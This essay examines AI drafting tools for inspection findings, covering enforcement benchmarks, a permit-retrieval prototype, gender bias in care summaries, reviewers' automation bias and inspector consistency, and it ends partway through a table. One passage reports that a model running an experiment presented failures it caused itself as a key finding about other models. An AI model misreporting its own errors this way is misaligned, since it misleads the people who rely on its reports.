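The best evidence on enforcement work comes from environmental regulation, where inspectors also turn records, measurements and interviews into findings. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 2,521 items from real Chinese cases of water, air and solid waste pollution. Its 14 tasks range from screening a citizen's complaint to deciding a penalty. Each item has an expected answer and a scoring guide, which people reviewed. Another language model graded the open-ended tasks.

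The scores of the five leading models, out of 100, varied far more between tasks than between kinds of pollution:

| Task | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of penalty | 82.8–89.4 |
| Explain the penalty result | 80.1–85.3 |
| Extract facts from several pieces of evidence | 66.5–97.3 |
| Decide the penalty | 50.8–67.8 |
| Combine several pieces of evidence | 23.6–49.5 |
| Find contradictions in the evidence | 22.5–29.1 |

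The models did well when the facts were settled and they only had to apply a rule. In one case, they reliably matched false vehicle inspection reports to a fine and matched the fees charged for those reports to confiscation. They did badly when they had to decide which evidence to believe. Their performance dropped sharply in a case about farm wastewater, where they had to weigh where the sample came from, whether the treatment equipment was running and how a rapid test was done.

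OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at extracting facts (97.3) and lowest at combining them (23.6). In a hazardous waste case, it mentioned many of the facts but came closer to listing them than to building an argument. A much smaller Chinese model, Qwen3.6-27B, connected the buyer, the pumping tools, the truck, the unlabeled barrels of used oil and the repeated sales into a chain of proof. A draft can therefore contain nearly every fact in the file and still not show why they amount to a violation. In the trench case, a model might include both workers' statements without pointing out that B's gives reason to ask why they were in the trench at all.

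Using a larger model would not necessarily solve this. Averaged across the stages of enforcement, GPT-5.5 scored about 66 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 61. Letting models write out their reasoning before answering had mixed effects. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 31.7 points at judging complaints but lost 13.2 at extracting evidence. The small model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 64.8 to 16.5 on the same extraction task. In one air pollution case, it went from extracting evidence to analyzing the violation and added details the evidence did not support. Models seem especially likely to make up facts when they start building a case before they have finished extracting the evidence.

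These results apply only partly to health and safety findings. The legal system is different, and grading by a language model adds some error. Yang and colleagues also tested models, not enforcement officers, so a score of 27 for finding contradictions doesn't show that officers would do better. Still, the contrast between applying rules and establishing facts probably carries over, since it appeared in all three kinds of pollution. It suggests that a drafting tool will be more dependable when it matches settled facts to 1926.652(a)(1) than when it has to work out what the foreman knew.

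### Dutch permits and the wrong plant

The high scores for rule matching depend on the model being given the right rule. In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) studied what happens when software has to find the rule first. They built a prototype around two neighboring coke plants at the Tata Steel works near IJmuiden in the Netherlands. The plants' permits share much of their vocabulary, but some conditions apply to only one plant.

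For each incident that the company had reported, the prototype worked in three steps:

1. It combined the report with air quality readings, weather data and residents' complaints from places that the emission could have reached.
2. It searched 42 permit conditions for those that looked most relevant, and gave up to eight of them to a language model.
3. The model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.1, wrote a report on the incident, with sections on the applicable conditions, compliance and missing data.

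This method, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model, is called retrieval-augmented generation. Any drafting tool that selects from a large body of regulations is likely to need something similar.

In a test on 74 incidents from March 2025, 58.1% of the reports produced with a common search method cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. Adding a second program to re-rank the search results reduced this to 47.3%. Labeling each condition by plant and then moving those for the wrong plant to the bottom of the list reduced it to zero.

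Standard quality measures hardly reflected the problem. One of them, faithfulness, is the share of statements in a report that its source material supports. Factual faithfulness stayed between 0.79 and 0.83 across the search methods, whether more than half of the reports cited the wrong plant's conditions or none did. The measure compares the report with whatever the search returned, so if the search returns a condition for the wrong plant and the model describes it accurately, the report counts as faithful. A regulator that bought a drafting tool based on its faithfulness score could miss this fault.

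The zero shows only that the labels kept out the other plant's conditions. The prototype could still have chosen the wrong conditions from those that remained. The same team also wrote the labels and used them both to sort the conditions and to count the errors. OSHA's overlapping excavation rules would be harder to label, because the right rule can depend on what happened in the trench that day.

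Jurkevicius and Hsu then removed one type of evidence at a time and had the model rewrite everything three times. With all the evidence, every summary of the month was "inconclusive" on whether a formal investigation was necessary. Without the air quality data, two out of three recommended one. This looks like hardening, since the model became more definite with less evidence, but an investigation might also be a sensible way to get the missing data. Three repeats are too few to tell.

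Removing the residents' complaints made almost no difference to the reports' scores or to the conditions they cited. The paper suggests that this is because the permits do not regulate complaints, so the model had no rule to attach them to. A model that organizes its draft around the text of the rule may likewise leave out Worker B's remark about the foreman's promise of a trench box, because no excavation rule mentions such a promise.

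The prototype was meant to screen incidents for further attention, not to decide whether the company had broken its permit. No inspectors took part, so the study can't show whether they would have found the reports useful or spotted the wrong conditions.

### Summaries of care records

Words of degree are harder to test than citations because there is often no single correct word. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority, copied each record with only the person's gender changed, and had language models summarize both versions. Any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model, so he could test for bias without deciding what an ideal summary would contain.

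Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. In one pair, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but described a woman with the same record as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between men and women on any of the measures. Because the bias differed between models, a regulator could not assume that its own tool had it or was free of it.

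In the CMS workbook, a fictional nursing home resident who "seems independent" turns out to have burn marks on his pants. A summary that called a woman independent, when it would have mentioned the same poor mobility in a man, could lead a surveyor to spend the visit with someone else. The surveyor would also have no second version of the record to compare the summary with.

Transcription tools in social work have made more obvious errors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers about them for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). One described an AI summary that indicated suicidal thoughts, although the client had not talked about suicide. The interviews show that such errors occur, but not how often. They are also the closest evidence of what an inspector would face when using such a tool on a recorded interview, because the social workers used the tools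 on real conversations.

### Newer models

Several of these results rest on models that are no longer the best available. Rickman's results come from models released in 2024 and are the most likely to be out of date. The Dutch study used GPT-5.1 and the Chinese benchmark used GPT-5.5, which are more recent, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken both. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its weaknesses are no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the general direction of progress.

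If he is right, drafts from the best models should rarely contain statements that nobody made, like the one attributed to the foreman. These models may also cite the wrong plant's conditions less often, because many of those conditions named the plant or one of its emission points, and a more careful model could detect the mismatch.

There is less reason to expect omissions to go away. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, however, the models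 had trouble identifying the key findings and tended to stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so there is reason for caution in using one model to check another's draft.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an earlier round in October gave six models 11 tasks. One failure in that round resembles what can go wrong in an inspection file. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Similarly, if an air sampling pump had a flat battery, a draft stating that "no airborne dust was detected" would be worthless as a finding, even if every number in it were correct.

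Epoch's researchers graded research, data analysis and design tasks, not inspections. They found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that called for judgment, which agrees with the Chinese results. The set of tasks that models do well is also changing. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

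Regulators do not always use the best model. Both of Ofsted's tools, for example, run on small models that were old by late 2026. Results that are out of date for the strongest models may still apply to the tool on an inspector's laptop, and each regulator would have to test the version it runs.

### What drafts can add to a file

The same abilities can also improve a finding. A model can compare the inspector's notes with the list of things the agency has to prove and point out what is missing. For the trench, it might produce this:

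> The notes do not record when the foreman last visited the trench, who dug it, or whether a competent person inspected it that day. Worker B's account of the foreman's instruction may support a defense.

This is probably more valuable than a polished paragraph, particularly if it reaches the inspector while the foreman is still there to answer questions.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this. In the Dutch study, the reports received full marks for identifying missing data with every search method and every model, although a language model awarded the marks and the models had been told to include a section on gaps. One task in the Chinese benchmark was to turn a complaint into an inspection plan covering what to examine, what evidence to collect and whom to interview. GPT-5.5 scored 86.9, while the other four leading models scored between 27.8 and 49.4, so the choice of model matters.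 When DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoned step by step about one vague complaint, it identified the hearsay, the unnamed culprit and the missing times, and did not recommend an inspection based on them.

A checklist of legal elements can produce some of these prompts without AI. Unlike a checklist, a model can work from untidy notes and flag that "foreman arr. as I left" bears on employer knowledge but doesn't settle whether the employer knew. Neither will help with a hazard the inspector never noticed.

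Plain language is a more modest benefit. The person who has to correct the hazard may be a foreman or a care home manager with no legal training, for whom inspectors' shorthand is of little use. A model can expand the abbreviations, shorten the sentences and explain what a "protective system" is. But plainer wording often sounds more certain. An instruction to write simply could lead a model to turn "The trench may have been open since the previous day, according to one worker" into "The trench had been open for a day".

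Models' findings should be compared with what inspectors write unaided. Inspectors also leave things out and turn guesses into facts, especially when they write up a visit late in the evening several days afterward. An inspector in a hurry might also have written that the foreman was present. None of these tests had inspectors and models write findings from the same evidence, so it is not yet possible to say whose findings would contain more faults.

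## How well professionals catch errors in drafts they review

A fault in a draft reaches the employer only if both the inspector and the supervisor let it through. Regulators that build drafting tools rely on them to catch it. Researchers have measured how well professionals do similar work, with results ranging from very good to alarming. They tested mostly doctors and some police officers, so the figures don't apply directly to inspectors.

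### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and found that the bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A person makes an error of commission by acting on something the machine got wrong, such as when an inspector signs a draft that wrongly says the foreman was present during the inspection. A person makes an error of omission by missing something the machine did not point out, such as when an inspector forgets Worker B's account of the foreman's instruction because the draft doesn't mention it.

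Anchoring occurs when a first version or number influences a reviewer's later judgment, even though the reviewer is free to change it. Suppose an AI-written draft gives an employer ten days to protect a trench, and the inspector would have allowed two days without seeing the draft. The inspector decides that ten days is too long and changes it to six. Although the inspector rejected the draft's figure, the deadline is still four days longer than it would otherwise have been. A colleague's suggestion could have had the same effect.

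Automation bias typically leaves an unedited sentence in the file that conflicts with the inspector's notes, while anchoring can leave an edit, which looks like evidence of independent judgment.

Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals. They concluded that training or instructions can't prevent it. Much of their explanation is that people monitor a system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This pattern is known as complacency, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Their review is much older than language models, but there is no obvious reason for the human behavior it describes to have changed.

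### Why checking differs from writing

A reviewer checks whether each sentence in a draft finding is right, which makes omissions hard to find, as the trench draft showed. A proper search for them would take most of the work of writing the finding, which means using notes and memories to decide what happened and what matters.

*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and other healthcare, reports the same difficulty among clinicians.

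The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favorably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

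In the trench case, an inspector can change "was present during the inspection" to "arrived as the inspector was leaving" in a few seconds. Checking whether the trench had really been open since the previous day could require a phone call to Worker A, who may not answer. Both sentences bear on what the employer knew, but an inspector with four more drafts to finish is more likely to correct the first than to check the second.

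### Doctors who missed planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an inspector's review, because the participants edited drafted text and then decided whether to send it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the study. Twenty practicing primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained seeded errors, which are known mistakes that researchers place in a draft to see whether reviewers catch them:

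- a typo in the name of a medication;
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI's drafts. Only five flagged the problem with the diabetic child, and one caught all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

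Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty messages unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited a faulty message without correcting the error. A regulator that used edit counts to check whether inspectors were reviewing their drafts would have judged those doctors careful.

The study was small, and nobody's health depended on the answers. It also doesn't show how often the same doctors would have made comparable mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. Busy doctors can misspell a drug's name or rely on old vaccination guidance when they write without AI, too.

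Bitterman, who worked with Chen and colleagues on a 2024 study of AI-drafted messages to cancer patients, told TechTarget that clinicians could miss harmful errors as they relied more on language models. She called human review an essential safety step, but not a complete solution.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested advice rather than drafts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After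 statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

That gap is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected the doctors' work only in those three, the gap there must have been about twice as large. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The training didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

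Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which is somewhat like a severity classification. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after a system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

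| Reader's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The readers believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The results also don't distinguish automation bias from anchoring. A reader who chose the wrong category may have accepted the suggestion unchecked, or may have looked carefully but not moved far enough from it.

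In July 2026, Taib and colleagues published a study of radiologists who read mammograms with software that marked suspicious areas. When the software wrongly marked nothing, the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at the images less closely. False alarms hurt their performance much less, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. The radiologists were skeptical of the software's marks but seem to have trusted it when it marked nothing.

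This evidence matters most for MSHA's planned headset, because a mine inspector who gets no alert while passing a conveyor is in much the same position as a radiologist reading an unmarked mammogram. It is weaker evidence about written drafts, but it is consistent with the low number of doctors who noticed what was missing from the reply about the diabetic child.

### Reviews that went better

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, found no such harm. Three readers, one a board-certified radiologist and two in training, wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from an AI draft and the others from the standard template, which describes a normal chest. The researchers had deliberately put one to three errors in half of the AI drafts.

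The median time for a report fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. An independent radiologist counted an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report with drafts and 0.38 with the template. That is about eight errors in 30 reports compared with eleven in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The result is encouraging but tentative. Only about 15 of the reports began with a faulty draft, and one of the three readers took longer on average with drafts than without. Four of the researchers also work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI. The conditions were favorable as well, because the readers had the scan open beside the text and the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft. If a draft described a lung nodule that wasn't there, the highlight let the reader check the scan for it at once, but a finding missing from the draft would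 have had no highlight.

Results from larger-scale use are similar. Huang and colleagues found that AI-drafted reports on plain X-rays helped radiologists work faster in everyday clinical practice without reducing clinical quality, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025).

People do much better when finding errors is the whole job. For *RadMatch* (2026), a project on grading radiology reports, four board-certified radiologists searched reports for errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three errors in total. They logged an average of 2.7 in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. They evidently missed some, especially in the worst reports, and some of the errors they logged may not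 have been the planted ones. They still did far better than the doctors did with their messages. A doctor clearing an inbox is trying to answer the patient, and looking for mistakes is at best secondary. An inspector finishing a report is probably more like that doctor than like the radiologists.

Frequent, obvious errors are also easier to catch, because someone who finds a mistake in most drafts soon learns to read every line. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

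Clinicians also seem to have been more demanding in live use than Biro's participants were. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilot programs rarely used AI-drafted replies and almost always edited the ones they did use. Dealing with a real patient and being free to ignore a draft may both make people more careful. An inspector whose agency expects every report to start from a draft would not have that freedom.

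There is also some evidence against anchoring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. The researchers looked for systematic differences between notes doctors wrote with and without its help. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and there were no detectable differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the method looks for patterns across many notes, so it would not reveal a doctor who copied one wrong detail about one patient.

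### Officials who trusted advice selectively

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’*. Like inspectors, these officers use discretion when they apply general rules to particular situations.

Each officer read up to three crime scenarios and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places, and some officers also received a short explanation of the recommendation. The researchers had learned from interviews which place would match officers' professional intuition. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to flee by highway in a fast car, so a position near the highway fits their intuition.

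Officers trusted the advice more when it agreed with their intuition, and the more they trusted it, the more likely they were to follow it. Explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes, is a greater risk for such officials than automation bias. They cite an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which also found no general deference to algorithms, though its participants were more willing to trust advice that fitted existing stereotypes.

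The police officers trusted advice that matched their intuition modestly more than advice that went against it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice matched and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it did not. They still had a fair amount of trust in recommendations they would not have made themselves. The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment shows whose advice officers accept but not whether they catch errors.

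### How both patterns can hold

One possible explanation is that experts are careful when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Biro's doctors and Taib's radiologists were experts doing familiar work.

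It seems to matter more whether reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's output. A police officer who hears of a cash machine robbery immediately thinks of the highway and can compare the recommendation with that idea. A doctor who opens a parent's message together with a draft reply about a stomach virus may never form a separate diagnosis, because the draft already contains a plausible one and stomach viruses are common.

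On this account, selective trust and automation bias come from the same shortcut. People look for signs that something is wrong and stop checking if they find none. A draft gives such a sign when it contradicts what the reviewer believes, but not when it agrees with the reviewer or when the reviewer reads it before forming an opinion.

Inspectors would therefore catch some kinds of error much more reliably than others. Suppose an inspector left the trench convinced that the foreman had been careless. The inspector would immediately correct a draft that said the employer had told the crew to stay out and that the evidence therefore did not support a citation. But the inspector would probably miss a false statement that the foreman was present during the inspection, because it fits what the inspector already thinks. The remaining errors would then tend to support the inspector's first impression,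 and an employer might reasonably object more to that than to the same number of random mistakes.

### How many errors remain

What reaches the employer depends on both the draft and the review:

> errors left = number of findings × draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that each finding has at most one error and that the reviewer adds no new ones.

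| Errors in 100 drafts | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0% | 4 |

Switching from the tool with ten errors to the one with four cuts the errors in the drafts by 60%. If reviewers become half as effective because the drafts have improved, the number of errors they miss falls only from 4 to 2.8, or by 30%. If they stop checking altogether, all four errors get through, and the final accuracy is no better than with the first tool.

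Reviewers could reach that last row while working just as hard as before. Suppose six of the original ten errors are obvious, such as a wrong street name, and four are subtle, such as a dropped "I think". A reviewer who catches only the obvious ones has a catch rate of 60%. If the developers then fix the obvious errors, the same reviewer's catch rate drops to zero, because only the subtle ones remain. The employer receives four faulty findings either way, because the new tool only removes errors the reviewer was already catching.

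In Biro's experiment, 4 of the 18 draft messages (22%) contained an error, and at most 35% of the doctors caught any given error. At those rates, at least 14 out of 100 messages would go out with an error. No sensible regulator would deploy a tool that was wrong so often, but the low catch rate is a reason not to assume that reviewers will catch 60% of errors.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. In *RadMatch*, the researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. Similarly, an inspection finding that gives the wrong color for the excavator is less serious than one that gives the wrong account of the foreman. A catch rate for errors that could change the outcome would be more informative than one for all errors.

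None of this says whether drafts make findings better or worse, because findings written by hand contain errors too. Reviewed drafts leave fewer errors than handwriting if

> catch rate > 1 − (handwritten error rate ÷ draft error rate)

If inspectors make errors in 5 out of 100 findings and the tool makes errors in 10, reviewers have to catch more than half of the tool's errors for the reviewed drafts to have fewer errors than the inspectors' own findings. The drafts would be more accurate even without review if inspectors made errors in 10 out of 100 findings and the tool in 4.

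The closest figures again come from radiology. In *The practice of radiology needs to change*, Maskell estimates that errors occur in 3% to 5% of ordinary reports and 20% to 30% of reports on complex scans such as CT and MRI. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists assessed the original human report and an AI-generated one for the same X-rays, and found sentences with errors in 11.0% of the human reports and 12.3% of the AI reports. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally good.

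With those rates, a reviewer would need to catch only about 11% of the AI's errors to match the human reports. Catching 35%, the rate in Biro's experiment, would leave 8 errors per 100, compared with 11 in the human reports. A weak review may therefore be good enough when the AI's drafts are about as accurate as the professional's own.

This may not hold for inspection findings. The software in that study worked from the X-ray, which contains most of what a radiologist needs. A drafting tool has only what the inspector wrote down or recorded, which may leave out many of the facts that decide a trench case. The kind of error could also change even if the error rate stays the same. If inspectors' own mistakes are mostly typos and missing measurements, and the tool's are mostly doubts stated as facts, employers would be worse off at the same error rate.

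### When errors become rare

Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study may have become less attentive because most of the drafts were fine, since complacency increases with a system's reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An inspector whose first 30 drafts are accurate will probably read the next one differently from an inspector who found an invented interview in their second draft.

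The experiments contained far more errors than a good tool would produce. Biro put errors in 22% of the drafts, Dratsch used wrong suggestions in 24% of the mammograms, and Acosta and Qazi put errors in half of their cases. Real inspectors would have little reason to expect an error, so they might catch a smaller share than these participants did.

Suppose a tool makes a serious error in one draft out of 50, and an inspector reviews ten drafts a week. The inspector would receive a draft with a serious error about once every five weeks. If the inspector catches 30% of these errors, that is about one catch every 17 weeks. In the nearly four months between catches, the inspector would have reason to think that the drafts are reliable and that checking them is wasted effort. The inspector would learn of the missed errors only if an employer complained.

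Reading less closely could seem reasonable to an inspector. If a careful check takes ten minutes, the inspector would spend about 28 hours checking for each serious error caught. That may well be worthwhile when an error could lead to a large fine for an employer or leave workers in a dangerous trench. But the agency would have to allow for those hours, and regulators are adopting these tools largely to save time.

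### From doctors to inspectors

Inspectors have one clear advantage over most of the people in these experiments, because they saw the site themselves. The patients in Biro's study were fictitious, so the doctors had no memory of them to compare with the drafts. An inspector who stood beside the trench can compare the draft with what they remember of the road, the ladder and the two men at the bottom.

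The closest parallel is a doctor who reviews an AI-drafted note of their own conversation with a patient. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 such encounters. Clinicians mostly changed facts. Edits to orders, such as tests and procedures, appeared in 40.0% of cases and edits to symptoms in 30.3%, compared with 7.2% for style. They corrected discrepancies, added details from their specialty and adjusted how certain a diagnosis sounded. An inspector who restored Worker A's "I think" would also be adjusting how certain a statement sounded.

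However, edits show only what clinicians noticed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot with the same limit. In it, 31 doctors used an AI tool for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors and omissions. A doctor who had forgotten a patient's remark could not have reported that it was missing.

Legal scrutiny may also help inspectors catch errors. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose records faced more legal and billing scrutiny reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. An OSHA inspector knows that an employer may contest a citation and that a lawyer may ask about every sentence. This should make inspectors more careful with citations than with routine reports that nobody is likely to challenge.

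Delay makes it harder for inspectors to catch errors in a draft. A radiologist can look at the scan again while reading the draft, and a doctor often signs a note soon after the visit. An inspector may not see the draft until several days and several sites later, when the contractor has already filled in the trench. By then the inspector may no longer be sure whether the foreman arrived before or after the last photograph was taken. A fluent draft could resolve that doubt, and the inspector would then be checking the draft against a memory it had helped to form. Having been on site therefore helps most on the same day and with things the inspector saw directly. It helps less with what a worker said in passing, although the finding that an employer knew about a hazard often depends on such remarks.

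If a supervisor working only from the file independently caught 60% of the errors that the inspector missed, four remaining errors would fall to 1.6. In practice the supervisor would probably catch fewer, because errors missed by someone who had been at the trench are likely to be harder to catch, and because both people would have started from the same draft. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias affects teams is another reason not to treat a second signature as an independent check.

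Inexperienced inspectors are likely to need the most help and to be the least able to review a draft properly. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated only a fifth of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, less than half the rate of the most experienced. OSHA is trying to fill its vacancies, so if it introduced a drafting tool soon, many of the inspectors checking the drafts would have written few findings themselves.

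## How much inspectors differ and whether drafts would make findings consistent

Regulators hope that AI will make findings more consistent as well as quicker to write. MSHA expects this of its headset, and CQC is exploring it for its new digital system. Inspectors now differ in what they notice, whether they think it breaks a rule, how serious they judge it to be and how they describe it. A tool that drafts from an inspector's notes can make the descriptions much more consistent, but it can do very little about differences in what inspectors notice.

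### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

Inspectors usually work alone, so most inspection records can't show whether violations reflect a strict inspector or a dirty kitchen. *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, addressed this problem by reporting a randomized trial with the health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Ho randomly assigned half of the food inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting with a randomly selected colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, but each scored the violations separately before they compared results.

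Pairs of inspectors who saw identical conditions cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of inspections, according to *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019). The figure appears to count every visit with at least one difference, so a pair could agree on almost the whole code and still count as disagreeing. Becky Elias managed the county's food program and helped lead the trial, so she was not a neutral observer, but she had little reason to exaggerate how much her own staff disagreed.

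In an essay on the trial, Ho describes two Seattle inspectors who saw the same raw-egg Caesar dressing at a restaurant and disagreed about whether to cite it. Ho attributes such differences partly to how serious inspectors thought a risk was and partly to how they applied the code, whose federal model is nearly 800 pages long. In the later account, from 2019, inspectors disagreed about citations even when they agreed about the risks. If that account is right, software that matches facts to rules could remove much of the disagreement. If inspectors also disagree about the risk, the software could do so only by influencing their judgment of it.

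### Measuring agreement

Inter-inspector agreement is how often different inspectors reach the same finding on the same conditions. The rate depends heavily on whether one counts individual items or whole forms. Suppose a form has 50 items, and two inspectors have a 98.2% chance of agreeing on each one, independently of the others. They would agree on the whole form in only about 40% of visits, because 0.982 to the power of 50 is about 0.40.

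High agreement on items can also be misleading, because most items in most kitchens are fine. Two inspectors who hardly ever cite anything will agree nearly all the time without looking. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here two inspectors check 100 kitchens for one violation, such as a blocked handwashing sink:

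| | B cites | B does not cite |
|---|---|---|
| **A cites** | 5 | 5 |
| **A does not cite** | 5 | 85 |

If two inspectors visit the same 100 kitchens and each cites ten, they might agree in 90. If their decisions were independent, they would both cite about one kitchen and both pass about 81, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each inspector instead cited 50 kitchens and they still agreed in 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The same raw agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of consistency when violations are rare.

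Kappa measures how much inspectors agree, not whether they are right. If software proposes the same ten citations to two inspectors and both accept them all, kappa rises to 1, even if five of the citations are wrong. A regulator that judged a drafting tool by agreement between its users could mistake shared errors for an improvement. It would also need to know the actual conditions at each site, such as which kitchens really had a blocked sink.

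### Strict inspectors, tired inspectors and familiar ones

Ordinary inspection records can show differences in strictness if enough inspectors visit the same places. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) compared consecutive visits to Chicago restaurants by different groups of inspectors, labeled by color. The purple group often found violations where the brown group had just found none, and the reverse happened much less often. Each group's violation rate in these shared restaurants was close to its overall rate, which suggests that the gap comes more from the inspectors than from the restaurants.

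Kitchens do change between visits, though. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) found that two violations related to food temperature appeared more often in summer. Comparing a July inspection with a January one would therefore mix the effect of the weather with differences between inspectors. The King County pairs avoided this problem because both inspectors were in the kitchen at the same time.

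Inspectors are also inconsistent with themselves. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel tested how the order of visits in a day affects what inspectors cite. An earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), describes the data, which cover 12,017 food inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. The analysis compares visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so the results don't just reflect some inspectors being stricter or some kitchens being dirtier.

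These are the main effects on the number of violations cited, from the published estimates that accompany Ibanez and Toffel, in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*:

| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
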